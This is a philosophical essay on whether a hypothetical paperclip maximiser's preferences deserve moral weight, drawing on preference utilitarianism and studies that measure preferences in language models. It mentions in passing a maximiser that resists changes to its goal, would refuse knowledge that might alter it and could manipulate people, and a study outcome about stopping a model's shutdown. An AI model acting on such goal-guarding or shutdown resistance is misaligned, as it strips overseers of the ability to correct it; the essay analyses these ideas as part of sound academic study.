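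We could also require that the agent judge its goals to be worth pursuing, as Vulcans do. The factory may not meet this condition. It would act as though paperclips were important, but it could do so by calculating which action leads to the most paperclips, without any concept of importance.

Kammerer prefers a scale to a cut-off. The simplest ways of valuing something, which some biologists attribute even to bacteria, are at the bottom. An attitude close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called caring, in which someone wants a thing to thrive in its own way and also wants to go on wanting that, is near the top. The maximiser is hard to place on this scale. It plans better than any human, but paperclips have no way of thriving, and it values its desire for them only as a means to getting more of them. It would let someone rewire it to love staples if that led to more paperclips.

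The hardest case for this approach may be a firm. Firms gather information, make plans and revise them, and a firm may pursue growth that no employee cares about. It seems to act on beliefs about as well as the factory does. Yet most people think a firm's aims matter only because of the people they affect. If its desire for growth counted in its own right, we would have to add the firm's wish to those of its shareholders, staff and customers. Requiring consciousness avoids this, assuming firms are not conscious. Kammerer could instead put firms low on his scale, but he would need a reason that didn't also apply to the factory.

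The problem of overextension is a good reason to reject the thinnest notion of a preference, but rejecting it does not exclude the maximiser. The mobile factory meets any standard of planning and understanding that a dog can meet. To exclude the factory, we need to require consciousness, feeling, or something like Frankfurt's caring, and the last of these would probably exclude the dog too. Someone who excludes the factory's preferences might still have other reasons to tolerate the factory.

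### Preferences measured in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out whether existing AI systems have preferences. The researchers made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a ceramic mug, receiving $5,000 and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

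They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mug has an average utility of 0, the $5,000 has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the money about 84% of the time.

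If a model answered at random, no such function would predict its choices on new pairs better than chance. When the researchers simulated a random chooser, the fitted function predicted 50.3% of its held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. More capable models generally had more coherent preferences, and the largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1% of the time. In larger models, the researchers could also predict the utilities fairly accurately from the model's internal activity, which is some evidence that the preferences are more than a convenient summary of behaviour.

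However, it can be easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its probability of choosing A should never fall as A gets better. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed, with individual models ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, but this did not reliably carry over to comparisons with unrelated outcomes. Larger models were not consistently more coherent, though models generally did better when they could reason before answering.

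This test is very strict. Each sequence summarises 140 answers and fails if it dips even slightly at any point. The choices mostly moved in the right direction, and many people would presumably fail the test too.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise a more serious doubt. They also found coherent choices. Across seven models, utilities fitted to some of the answers predicted 94.4% of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that if they won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred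 the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have tried harder.

A paperclip maximiser would write the best essay it could if the prize were paperclips. The models' rankings don't seem to motivate them in this way, at least in these tasks, though they may have more influence elsewhere. The models' work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

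If agency is what counts, whether a ranking motivates the agent matters much more than whether the ranking is coherent. A thermostat set to 22.5 degrees has a coherent ranking of temperatures, by how close they are to 22.5. People often change their minds when someone rewords a question, and they don't matter any less for it. For anyone who thinks that preferences must be felt, or that the agent must be conscious, even much better test results would leave the main question open, because Carlsmith's longing maximiser and his mobile factory could make the same choices on every test and work equally hard for paperclips.

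## Whether a final goal can be mistaken

Suppose a maximiser is conscious, longs for paperclips and meets every other condition for having preferences that count. A moral realist can still object that paperclips are not worth wanting for their own sake. People want them to hold papers together, but the maximiser would make them even in a galaxy with no paper. If its goal is a mistake, satisfying it might do no more good than giving cherry pie to someone who wants it but doesn't know they are allergic to cherries.

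The person with the allergy has a false belief about cherries, though, whereas the maximiser may know everything about paperclips. So the realist has to show that a final goal can be mistaken even when the agent is right about all the other facts.

### Parfit's reply to Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought a final goal could not be mistaken. He held that reasoning deals with what is true or false, and a desire cannot be either. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. On his view, a desire is unreasonable only if it depends on a mistaken belief. In an interview, Parfit (1995) rejected the idea, usually credited to Hume, that we can care about anything, although he said it had become the dominant view in much of philosophy and economics.

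In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that we have reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be irrational because it gives us no reason to act. Our reason for doing something is seldom just that we want to do it. For example, we read a book because it is witty, or because it explains why the universe exists. Parfit thinks it is irrational to desire something if nothing about it makes it worth desiring.

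Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain next Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He knows that the calendar is only a convention and that he will be the one who suffers. Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

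Nobody is indifferent to future Tuesdays, but many people care less about pain that is further away. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit also imagines a man who cares greatly about strangers within a mile of his home and very little about strangers just outside that limit. Parfit thinks both men are irrational too.

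These examples don't apply easily to the maximiser. Each man cares about something but arbitrarily excludes part of it. The maximiser cares about every paperclip equally, wherever and whenever it exists. It would be more like Parfit's men if it ignored paperclips made on Tuesdays. Its indifference to people doesn't show that its goal is mistaken either, because Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational.

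That leaves the claim that paperclips are in no respect worth desiring. Parfit is fairly generous about what is. He discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because they like the idea, and calls this "an excellent whim". If parsley on the moon is acceptable, a few paperclips there should be too. But nobody would turn the Earth into parsley on a whim. Parfit treats irrationality as a matter of degree, so a realist could say that the maximiser's mistake is one of proportion, since there may be some reason to want the first paperclip on the moon but hardly any to want the trillionth.

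### The argument from agony

Parfit later argued that subjectivism must be false. Sobel (2011) sets out the argument in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. We all have a reason now to avoid future agony. If subjectivism is true, we have that reason only if avoiding the agony would serve a desire we have now, or would have now after informed deliberation. Someone could lack any such desire. Subjectivism implies that this person has no reason to avoid the agony, which Parfit thinks is plainly false.

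Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, but thinks subjectivists can explain it. Parfit himself thinks the bad thing is having a sensation that we dislike, rather than the sensation itself, and that we don't dislike it for a reason. Sobel argues that this dislike looks very much like a kind of desire, and the kind subjectivists should trust most, since nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it. So a subjectivist could say that future agony matters because of how much the person will want it to stop. Parfit insists that subjectivists can appeal only to present desires, but Sobel finds this definition of subjectivism surprisingly narrow.

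If the argument from agony succeeds, it shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid something without wanting to avoid it. That isn't enough to show that the maximiser is making a mistake. A maximiser that feels nothing has no future agony to avoid. One that can suffer would have a reason not to accept an hour of agony for an extra paperclip, but we would still need to know whether the paperclip was worth the agony.

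The realist could add that *other people's* agony gives the maximiser a reason to stop. Most people would want to say this to a machine that was about to melt down a hospital. But in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called it controversial whether someone who doesn't care about others has a reason to help them, and he left the question open.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street defended Hume's side by imagining Parfit's example in more detail. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) describes one of her characters, Hortense, who books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She now looks more like two people in conflict within one body than one person with a strange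 preference.

In Street's other version, the man stays indifferent on Tuesday itself, because a quirk of evolution makes him calm about pain on that day. He seems much less irrational, but in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Richard Chappell (2009) suggests that this is because he isn't really suffering. Chappell's better test is to offer the man a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, on the understanding that on Tuesday we will convince him it is Wednesday, so that he feels the pain in full. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would seem just as irrational as before.

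Chappell's test makes the man look irrational by getting us to imagine intense pain, but the paperclip case involves nothing comparable. The maximiser has no internal conflict either, since it protects its goal from change. It is a good example of what Street calls an "ideally coherent eccentric", an agent whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly.

Street thinks a consideration is a reason for an agent if the agent's judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. Some Kantian philosophers hope that this kind of scrutiny would lead every agent to morality, but Street thinks there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the cruel Roman emperor who values torturing children and whose other values and beliefs all support this. She grants that he would have a reason to torture them and that, by his own standards,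 he would be making no mistake.

Street grants much less than this may suggest. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post summarising her article of the same name, lists her replies to people who find her view repugnant. She says that hardly any real human is likely to be as coherent as this Caligula, and that if we could picture him in full detail, it might seem less strange that he has these reasons. She adds that the rest of us need not share them, and that we can condemn him and stop him.

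On Street's view, the maximiser has a reason to make paperclips, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to help. Her argument therefore removes the objection that the maximiser's preference is a mistake, but gives no positive reason to count it. The argument may not even apply to Carlsmith's mobile factory, which may make no judgements about reasons, and so have none for scrutiny to uphold.

A realist might argue that Street's own test for reasons could support realism. Suppose the realist judges that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and this judgement survives scrutiny in light of all the realist's other judgements. Street replies that the judgement would not survive, because the realist cannot explain how evolution led us to moral facts that are independent of our attitudes.

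### Would a more intelligent maximiser see its mistake?

People who believe in moral facts sometimes expect a superintelligent machine to discover them. They reason that a machine far better than us at physics and mathematics should also be better at ethics, and would realise that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

However, a wrong assumption in mathematics often leads to a contradiction, which a better reasoner is more likely to notice. The coherent Caligula can reason indefinitely without reaching one. A machine could also learn the moral facts and not act on them. Petersen notes that Bostrom extends his distinction between planning well and recognising moral facts to Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

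Petersen tries to show that a superintelligence may well become ethical anyway. He starts by noting that "paperclip" is hard to define. A programmer would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long or exist only in a simulation. If a paperclip must be able to clip paper for somebody, the maximiser becomes much less dangerous. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

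It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal, because correcting a goal requires a standard for judging it, and that standard then seems to be the real goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be overall coherence between the machine's beliefs and the possible versions of its goal. He argues that the machine would also have to consult its predecessors' goals, since software can copy and edit itself, leaving no sharp line between an agent's past self and its predecessors. The designers are predecessors too, and there is no sharp line between their goals and other people's. Petersen thinks a machine that works out its own goal by reconciling everyone's goals is doing something very close to ethics.

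The weakest step in Petersen's argument is from learning about other people's goals to adopting them. A machine might consult its designers' intentions to find out whether staples count as paperclips, and then ignore everything else they wanted. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also allows that someone might specify a paperclip so precisely, down to the alloy and the shape, that the machine had nothing left to learn about its goal. The maximiser in the philosophical puzzle is this kind of machine, so his argument at most makes it less likely that one will ever exist.

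### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky thinks the maximiser is not wrong about anything. He explained why with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, about a species that cares most about making heaps of pebbles. The pebble-sorters all agree that only some heaps are correct, but they can't say what makes them correct. One leader built a heap of 91 pebbles, and later generations scattered it in shame. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

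The reader can work out that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, which rules out 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103). The pebble-sorters have made real progress, and there is a fact about which heaps are correct in their sense. Some of them are sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build only correct heaps. They are wrong, because a machine could be brilliant at recognising primes and have no goal involving pebbles.

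Yudkowsky thinks our word "good" works in a similar way, referring to whatever human values pick out, including happiness, freedom, fairness and much else. On this view, if everyone took a pill that made them love murder, murder would not become good, just as 91 would not become prime if the pebble-sorters grew fond of it. A maximiser could know exactly what is good in this sense and use that knowledge to predict and manipulate people. It is trying to maximise something else, so its goal isn't a mistake about goodness.

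One might object that Yudkowsky's account makes it too hard to disagree. If a pebble-sorter says we ought to put all our gravel into prime heaps and we say we ought not to, we seem to be contradicting each other. On his account, though, we are talking about different things. We still can't both have the gravel, but our conflict is more like competing bids for a house than a disagreement about facts.

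Yudkowsky also argues that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and whether an argument changes its behaviour depends on how the mind works. For any mind that accepts an argument, we could in principle build another that rejects it. This is as true of arguments in logic and arithmetic as of arguments about paperclips. We could build a machine that always classifies 91 as prime, and it would be wrong. Likewise, moral arguments may be good even though they would not persuade the maximiser. Parfit's view does not require them to persuade everyone, since he thinks irrational agents are possible.

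### Pearce and the understanding of suffering

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants technology to abolish suffering, debated this with Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong, a discussion website about rationality. *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his side of the debate. He objects to an example in which a woman called Jane counts as rational for choosing a hamburger, saying that she ignores the cow's much stronger preference not to die. The discussion then turned to whether a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could understand suffering and not care about it.

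Pearce argues that a true superintelligence would know what agony feels like as well as how it affects behaviour. In his view, being disturbing is part of what agony is, so anyone who finds it unimportant hasn't understood it. A sadist who enjoys watching a panicking victim misunderstands how the panic feels. Once a mind understands other people's agony as well as its own, it has no basis for treating its own as special. Pearce thinks the sense of being at the centre of the universe is an illusion that evolved because it was useful.

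Yudkowsky replied that the maximiser can understand happiness and suffering without feeling them. It could trace every step by which pain makes a person scream, plead or write philosophy papers about pain, and could predict everything the person does. If we define understanding a motive to include sharing it, then humans don't understand paperclip maximisers either, because they don't feel compelled to make paperclips.

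Other critics pointed to psychopaths, who may read people's feelings well and use this skill to manipulate them. Pearce replied that psychopaths have a serious cognitive deficit, because they have an extreme form of the illusion that they are at the centre of things. Critics also noted that a maximiser might simulate suffering people so accurately that the simulations really suffered. Some part of the machine would then know exactly what agony is like, but the machine would carry on making paperclips unless that part controlled its plans.

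Much of this disagreement is about the word "understand". Pearce accepts that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn humans into paperclips without any insight into what it was doing to them, which is enough to support Yudkowsky's warning about dangerous machines. They still disagree about whether such a machine would be missing a fact. Knowing that a bat will turn left seems different from knowing what echolocation is like for the bat. But even if the maximiser lacks this second kind of knowledge, it could predict that gaining it would make it care less about paperclips. It would then refuse to find out, for the same reason that it resists any other change to its goal.

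This disagreement matters for views that count idealised preferences. If Pearce is right and full information includes the experience of agony, an idealised maximiser might want to prevent suffering rather than make paperclips. If Yudkowsky is right, it would want paperclips as much as ever. A defender of the maximiser could add that giving it a capacity for agony is closer to replacing it with a different agent than to informing it, just as training James Griffin to love caviar would change him without teaching him anything about caviar.

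Yudkowsky's comparison with paperclips is also awkward for Pearce. If Carlsmith's longing maximiser feels the absence of paperclips as terrible, and nobody can fully understand such a feeling and remain unmoved, then we would have to care about her paperclips. Pearce doubted whether such an experience was possible. He tried to imagine a single mind that felt the appeal of both bliss and paperclips, and admitted he was "floundering". In any case, he thinks ideally rational agents weigh everyone's preferences impartially by their strength, so he can hardly leave hers out.

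### Being mistaken and being owed help

Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, does not determine how much weight to give the maximiser's preferences. A realist need not ignore the maximiser for having the wrong goal, and a subjectivist need not respect it for having a goal of its own.

A realist could believe that satisfying preferences is good for its own sake, and that this is true whatever anyone thinks. That realist might agree that paperclips have no value but still think it good for the maximiser to get what it wants. Somebody who fulfils a friend's wish for parsley on the moon doesn't need to believe the moon is better with parsley. So the maximiser's preference can count even if the maximiser is wrong about what is worth wanting.

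Parfit's own version of realism gives the maximiser much less. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) argues that desires never provide reasons, and that the strength of our reason to fulfil a desire depends on how much good its fulfilment would do. But a desire can make other facts true that do provide reasons. If someone would enjoy getting what they want, or would be distressed without it, we have a reason to help. This would justify giving some paperclips to a maximiser who would otherwise lie awake in misery, but not sending her paperclips she will never hear about. It would not justify giving any to the mobile factory.

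Subjectivists can differ just as widely. Pearce imagines two slave owners, Jill and Jane, who believe that there are no moral facts. Both want a comfortable life and know that their slaves want freedom even more. Jill frees her slaves, and Jane keeps hers. Pearce says that only Jill is fully rational. He compares freeing the slaves to saving for old age, since Jill cannot feel her future wishes now any more than she can feel her slaves'.

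But a subjectivist needn't accept that Jane is mistaken. She might know exactly how much her slaves want freedom and not care, which is monstrous but involves no factual error. Jill can give other people's preferences equal weight because she cares about them equally, without believing that any fact requires it. If her concern extends to every agent, she will count the maximiser's wish for paperclips too. Another subjectivist might care only about people and animals, and give the maximiser's wish no weight. That subjectivist hasn't got a fact wrong either, but is open to Carlsmith's charge of imposing their own will on the maximiser.

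Yudkowsky's view also leaves open how much weight a paperclip maximiser's preferences should get. He is confident that a universe of happiness is better than a universe of paperclips, because "better" refers to what human values favour. Yet many humans value kindness to strangers, including strangers whose interests seem pointless to them. If the pebble-sorters asked us for a truckload of gravel, it might well be good, in our own sense of the word, to let them have it. Whether it would be good to let them have a mountain range depends on how far human kindness extends to creatures like them, and people who agree about what "good" means could still disagree about that.

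## Attempts to exclude some preferences by their content

Most defenders of preference satisfaction exclude some preferences, usually without claiming that any goal is objectively worthless. If one of these exclusions covers the desire for paperclips, they can keep their theory and ignore the maximiser.

Without filters, large numbers can justify almost anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable, and noted that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to prevail, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire was that intense. The legal scholar Howard Chang replies in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that the desires need not be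 intense if enough people have them. If a victim's wish is a million times as strong as each persecutor's, slightly more than a million persecutors will outweigh it. Giving the persecutors' wishes a hundredth of full weight only raises the number to just over 100 million. The victim is protected from any number of persecutors only if their wishes get no weight at all.

### Malicious preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) excludes antisocial preferences, listing sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Chang describes these as cases where people gain from others' unhappiness or lose from others' happiness. Harsanyi thinks our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person remains a member of the moral community,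 but we should disregard the hostile part of their personality.

The maximiser passes this test because the harm it causes is a side effect of what it wants, just as air pollution is a side effect of driving to the seaside. It might melt down a hospital's beds for their steel, but it would be just as satisfied with the same amount of steel from an asteroid. A sadist, by contrast, would be disappointed to learn that the victim was a dummy.

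Harsanyi did not think his list was complete. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we have to respect only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for identifying them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left the task of developing one for another occasion.

### Preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter. He thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences and ignore external ones, even kind ones. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is for their assignment to others. Chang quotes his example of a law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he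 despises Black people, which is an external one.

Dworkin's reason was that everyone has a right to be treated as an equal. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, he defined this as a right to the same respect and concern as anyone else, though not necessarily to the same share of everything. Suppose Cleo wants a scholarship with a strength of 10 and Dev wants it with a strength of 8. Dev also has three cousins who each want him to get it with a strength of 1. Cleo wins by 10 to 8 if we count only personal preferences, but Dev wins by 11 to 10 if we include his cousins' preferences. Cleo would then lose because fewer people are fond of her. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

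The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving the cousins out is undercounting, since they have wishes too. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, because it looks like double counting only if we have already decided that the cousins' wishes should not count. But he still excludes external preferences, because he thinks favouring some people over others conflicts with the impartiality that makes utilitarianism attractive.

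Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter to the magazine about Dworkin's essay that arguments for welfare programmes and charity have to rely on external preferences. This seems wrong, because hungry people want food for themselves, and a utilitarian can count that preference without counting what donors want.

The maximiser's preference is neither personal nor external by these definitions. It doesn't want paperclips on the far side of the Moon for its own enjoyment, and it doesn't care who else has them. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) later described a category that fits, impersonal preferences, which are about things other than one's own life or other people's lives, such as the progress of science or the survival of beautiful places one will never see.

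A rule that counts only personal preferences would exclude the maximiser's desire for paperclips. But Dworkin's argument for ignoring external preferences doesn't justify excluding it. He objects that counting them counts some people's benefit twice, and nobody else benefits from the paperclips.

### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". As Chang explains, Goodin would use "input filters" to exclude certain classes of preference when adding up what people want. Goodin suggested that the reasons for excluding a preference should come from the logic of the decision procedure itself. For example, if we add up preferences because everybody matters equally, we have a reason to exclude the wish that some people should matter less.

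Dworkin considered a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. He thought utilitarians could not be neutral about this wish, because their own theory implies that the Nazi's political theory is false. Chang thinks calling this neutrality a contradiction goes too far. Utilitarians can believe that a political theory is false and still count people's desire to see it put into practice. But the best policy would then depend partly on how popular false theories were, and utilitarians would have to poll people to find out.

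The maximiser has no theory about who matters. It doesn't think that humans deserve less than anyone else, and it would take iron from a person as readily as from any other source. It would prefer everyone to abandon utilitarianism if that led to more paperclips, but a selfish person would prefer the same if it led to a bigger house. Goodin's approach doesn't exclude the wish for a bigger house, so it is hard to see how it could exclude the wish for paperclips.

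### Preferences about one's own life

In Parfit's example, someone wishes for a stranger with a disease to recover, and the stranger does, but the person never finds out. It is hard to believe that the recovery improves that person's life. Parfit suggested that a preference theory of well-being could count only preferences about one's own life. Overvold's rule is one way to decide which preferences those are.

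The maximiser's goal fails Overvold's test, since paperclips can exist without the maximiser. But a small change to the goal would let it pass. Bostrom's original machine wanted to *manufacture* paperclips. If it wants to have made as many paperclips as possible, its preference is about its own life, like a novelist's ambition to write many novels. This machine would compete with other paperclip makers instead of helping them, but it would want everybody's steel just as much, so the restriction doesn't reliably solve the problem.

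The restriction also makes more sense as a theory of what is good for someone than as a theory of what we owe them. Tomasik imagines that you are the only person who hears a dying man ask to leave his fortune to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, you will receive some of the money, which you can give to important charities. There are practical reasons to be honest, such as preserving people's trust that others will carry out their dying wishes. Tomasik asks whether ignoring the wish is also wrong in itself, although the man is dead and cannot be disappointed. He finds the question difficult but leans towards yes, because he would want others to carry out his own wishes about the world.

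### Irrational and uninformed preferences

Harsanyi's focus on "true" preferences already rules out wishes based on factual mistakes, such as the wish for cherry pie. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he calls true preferences "informed" and adds that they must be genuine. A preference is "spurious" if it comes from a compulsion, such as a neurotic need to wash one's hands repeatedly, or from self-deception, such as pretending to like something because it is fashionable.

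This filter corrects people's mistakes about facts but lets them choose their own ends. If a drug addict carefully considers the evidence and decides that he would be better off keeping his habit, Harsanyi accepts this as his informed preference. He also mentions that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his very painful last illness so that he could think clearly. Freud's preference was informed even though most people would choose differently.

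The maximiser can know everything about paperclips and about the people it harms. Unlike the compulsive hand-washer, whose washing frustrates deeper preferences, it has no deeper preferences that pursuing paperclips could frustrate.

Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured. This desire grows stronger during the torture, even though the pig is in agony and gets no pleasure from it. The desire isn't malicious, is about the pig's own life and doesn't rest on a mistake, so it passes every test so far. Yet very few of us would satisfy it. Tomasik suggests giving weight to the parts of the pig's brain that suffer, even if they do not control its behaviour. This would help the pig, but it gives no reason to discount the preferences of a maximiser with no part that suffers from making paperclips.

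### A test case from conservation

Suppose an environmentalist wants a remote valley to remain wild. She will never go there, doesn't expect anyone else to, and would never find out if a company mined it. Tomasik mentions deep ecologists who want nature left untouched even if nobody is around to see it. The table compares the environmentalist with the maximiser and with a distant sadist, who wants someone to suffer in a place he will never see.

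| Which preferences count | Maximiser | Environmentalist | Distant sadist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All except antisocial ones (Harsanyi) | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| All except external ones (Dworkin's definition, read literally) | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Only personal ones (Dworkin's stricter wording) | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Those compatible with the reason for adding up preferences (Goodin) | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
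| Only those about one's own life (Parfit) | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Only informed and genuine ones (Harsanyi) | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Each of these filters treats the maximiser and the environmentalist alike, so anyone who uses one to exclude paperclips must also exclude the environmentalist's wish that the valley be left alone. If a wish for hungry people to be fed is excluded, their own preference for food still counts. There may be no personal preference to replace the environmentalist's wish, because a valley has no preferences and the animals in it may not want it to stay as it is.

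Chang offers two ways to make a strict filter less harsh. Dworkin would exclude even personal preferences that depend on moral or political views. Chang points out that this would mean ignoring the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and even trying to reduce how much they recycle. Chang would count people's moral views as far as they affect how those people want to live, but not as far as they concern what happens to everyone else. So the environmentalist's wish to spend her weekends recycling would count, but her wish about the valley still would not.

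Chang also argues that a theory can filter preferences and still give priority to the Pareto principle, whose stronger form is Harsanyi's condition about options that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. The filters would then matter only when people's preferences conflict. The principle would protect the valley if nobody wanted to mine it, and would give the maximiser any paperclips that nobody opposed. But if one person slightly preferred a car made from the valley's ore, the environmentalist's wish, however strong, would no longer protect the valley.

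### Expensive tastes

Dworkin separately objects to satisfying some preferences because they cost too much. This is part of his argument against equality of welfare, the view that society should distribute resources to make people's welfare as equal as possible. If welfare is preference satisfaction, this view implies that someone who needs champagne to be as satisfied as others are with beer should get more money than the others. Dworkin thinks this is unfair, though he finds it reasonable to give extra resources to someone who is blind.

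Dworkin makes a similar point about an impersonal preference. Charles wants no distinctive species ever to become extinct, but the government builds a useful dam that wipes out a fish called the snail darter. Charles cares about so little else that only a vast sum of public money, which he could spend on lobbying, would make him as satisfied as everybody else. Dworkin thinks equality doesn't require this payment, though it does require that Charles have an equal vote.

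Dworkin's argument is about whether to compensate Charles after the government's decision, so it doesn't imply that his preference should have no weight when the government decides whether to build the dam.

An expensive taste is also no advantage if we maximise *total* satisfaction. Suppose Fay gets one unit of satisfaction from every £2 of beer, Gil gets one unit from every £20 of champagne, and we have £110 to divide. To make them equally satisfied, we would give Gil £100 and Fay £10, so that each gets five units. To maximise the total, we would give Fay all £110, which produces 55 units and leaves Gil with nothing.

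Paperclips are cheap, but the maximiser never has enough of them. If we tried to give it as large a share of what it wants as we have of what we want, we might give it almost everything and still fail. Dworkin's objection is a good reason not to try, but it doesn't determine how much the maximiser's preference should count in a total.

Some egalitarians think expensive tastes are a problem because people sometimes choose to acquire them. *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015) describes this reply to Dworkin, which says society may refuse to compensate people for tastes they deliberately cultivated. A maximiser built to want paperclips did not cultivate its taste, although its designers' role may matter for other reasons.

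### The sadists and the desert

Carlsmith imagines sadists scattered across the universe who are all obsessed with one patch of desert. They want someone to suffer there, though they will never see it or learn what happens there. The victim's preference not to suffer may be far stronger than any one sadist's. But if there are enough sadists, a preference utilitarian has to side with them, which Carlsmith is not willing to do.

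Carlsmith thinks excluding the sadists and counting everybody else would again be imposing our will, because the sadists are others too.

He also describes a second case with the same structure. A huge number of maximisers want a particular patch of desert turned into paperclips, and one conservationist adamantly wants it to stay as sand. A preference utilitarian seems likely to side with the majority here, even though the numbers and strengths of the preferences could be exactly the same as in the sadists' case.

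Harsanyi could answer that excluding the sadists is not arbitrary, because it follows from the goodwill that led us to count preferences in the first place. This works for people who began with goodwill, but not for anyone who accepted James's argument that every demand has a claim simply because it exists. A subjectivist might also say that goodwill is just another thing *we* happen to want.

A better reply is that we can exclude the sadists without judging what is worth wanting. They would be less satisfied if nobody minded what happened in the desert, because they want someone to mind. The maximisers would be just as satisfied if the conservationist stopped caring about the sand. So we could adopt a rule against counting any preference *for* somebody else's suffering or frustration. The rule would apply to everyone and would be neutral between sand and paperclips. Its main drawback is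 that it would also exclude the wish to see a murderer suffer in prison, which some people consider just.

We are still the ones choosing this rule, but "imposing our will" is an odd description of what it does to the sadists. A helper who sends Carlsmith a cruise ticket he didn't want is at least doing something to him. If we refuse to torture someone in a desert, we do nothing to the sadists, and they never find out. Giving in to them would impose their will on the victim, who would be aware of it.

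Counting only preferences about one's own life would also protect the victim, because the suffering is part of the victim's life, while the desert isn't part of the sadists' lives. But in the second case, this filter would remove both the maximisers' and the conservationist's preferences, leaving no guidance about what to do with the desert. It would also still count the preferences of a sadist who watches and enjoys the suffering, since that enjoyment is part of the sadist's life. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Chang discusses, was willing to count even this enjoyment. He held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadists repel us because in our universe they invariably do harm.

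### Evil goals and pointless ones

The strongest reasons for excluding the sadists do not apply to the maximiser. In an example that Chang reports, the economist Amartya Sen compares two ways an egalitarian government could benefit a poorer man at a rich man's expense. It could give him some of the rich man's money, or it could let him torture the rich man for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each man has the same utility in both cases, so anyone who looks only at utilities has to call the two cases equally good.

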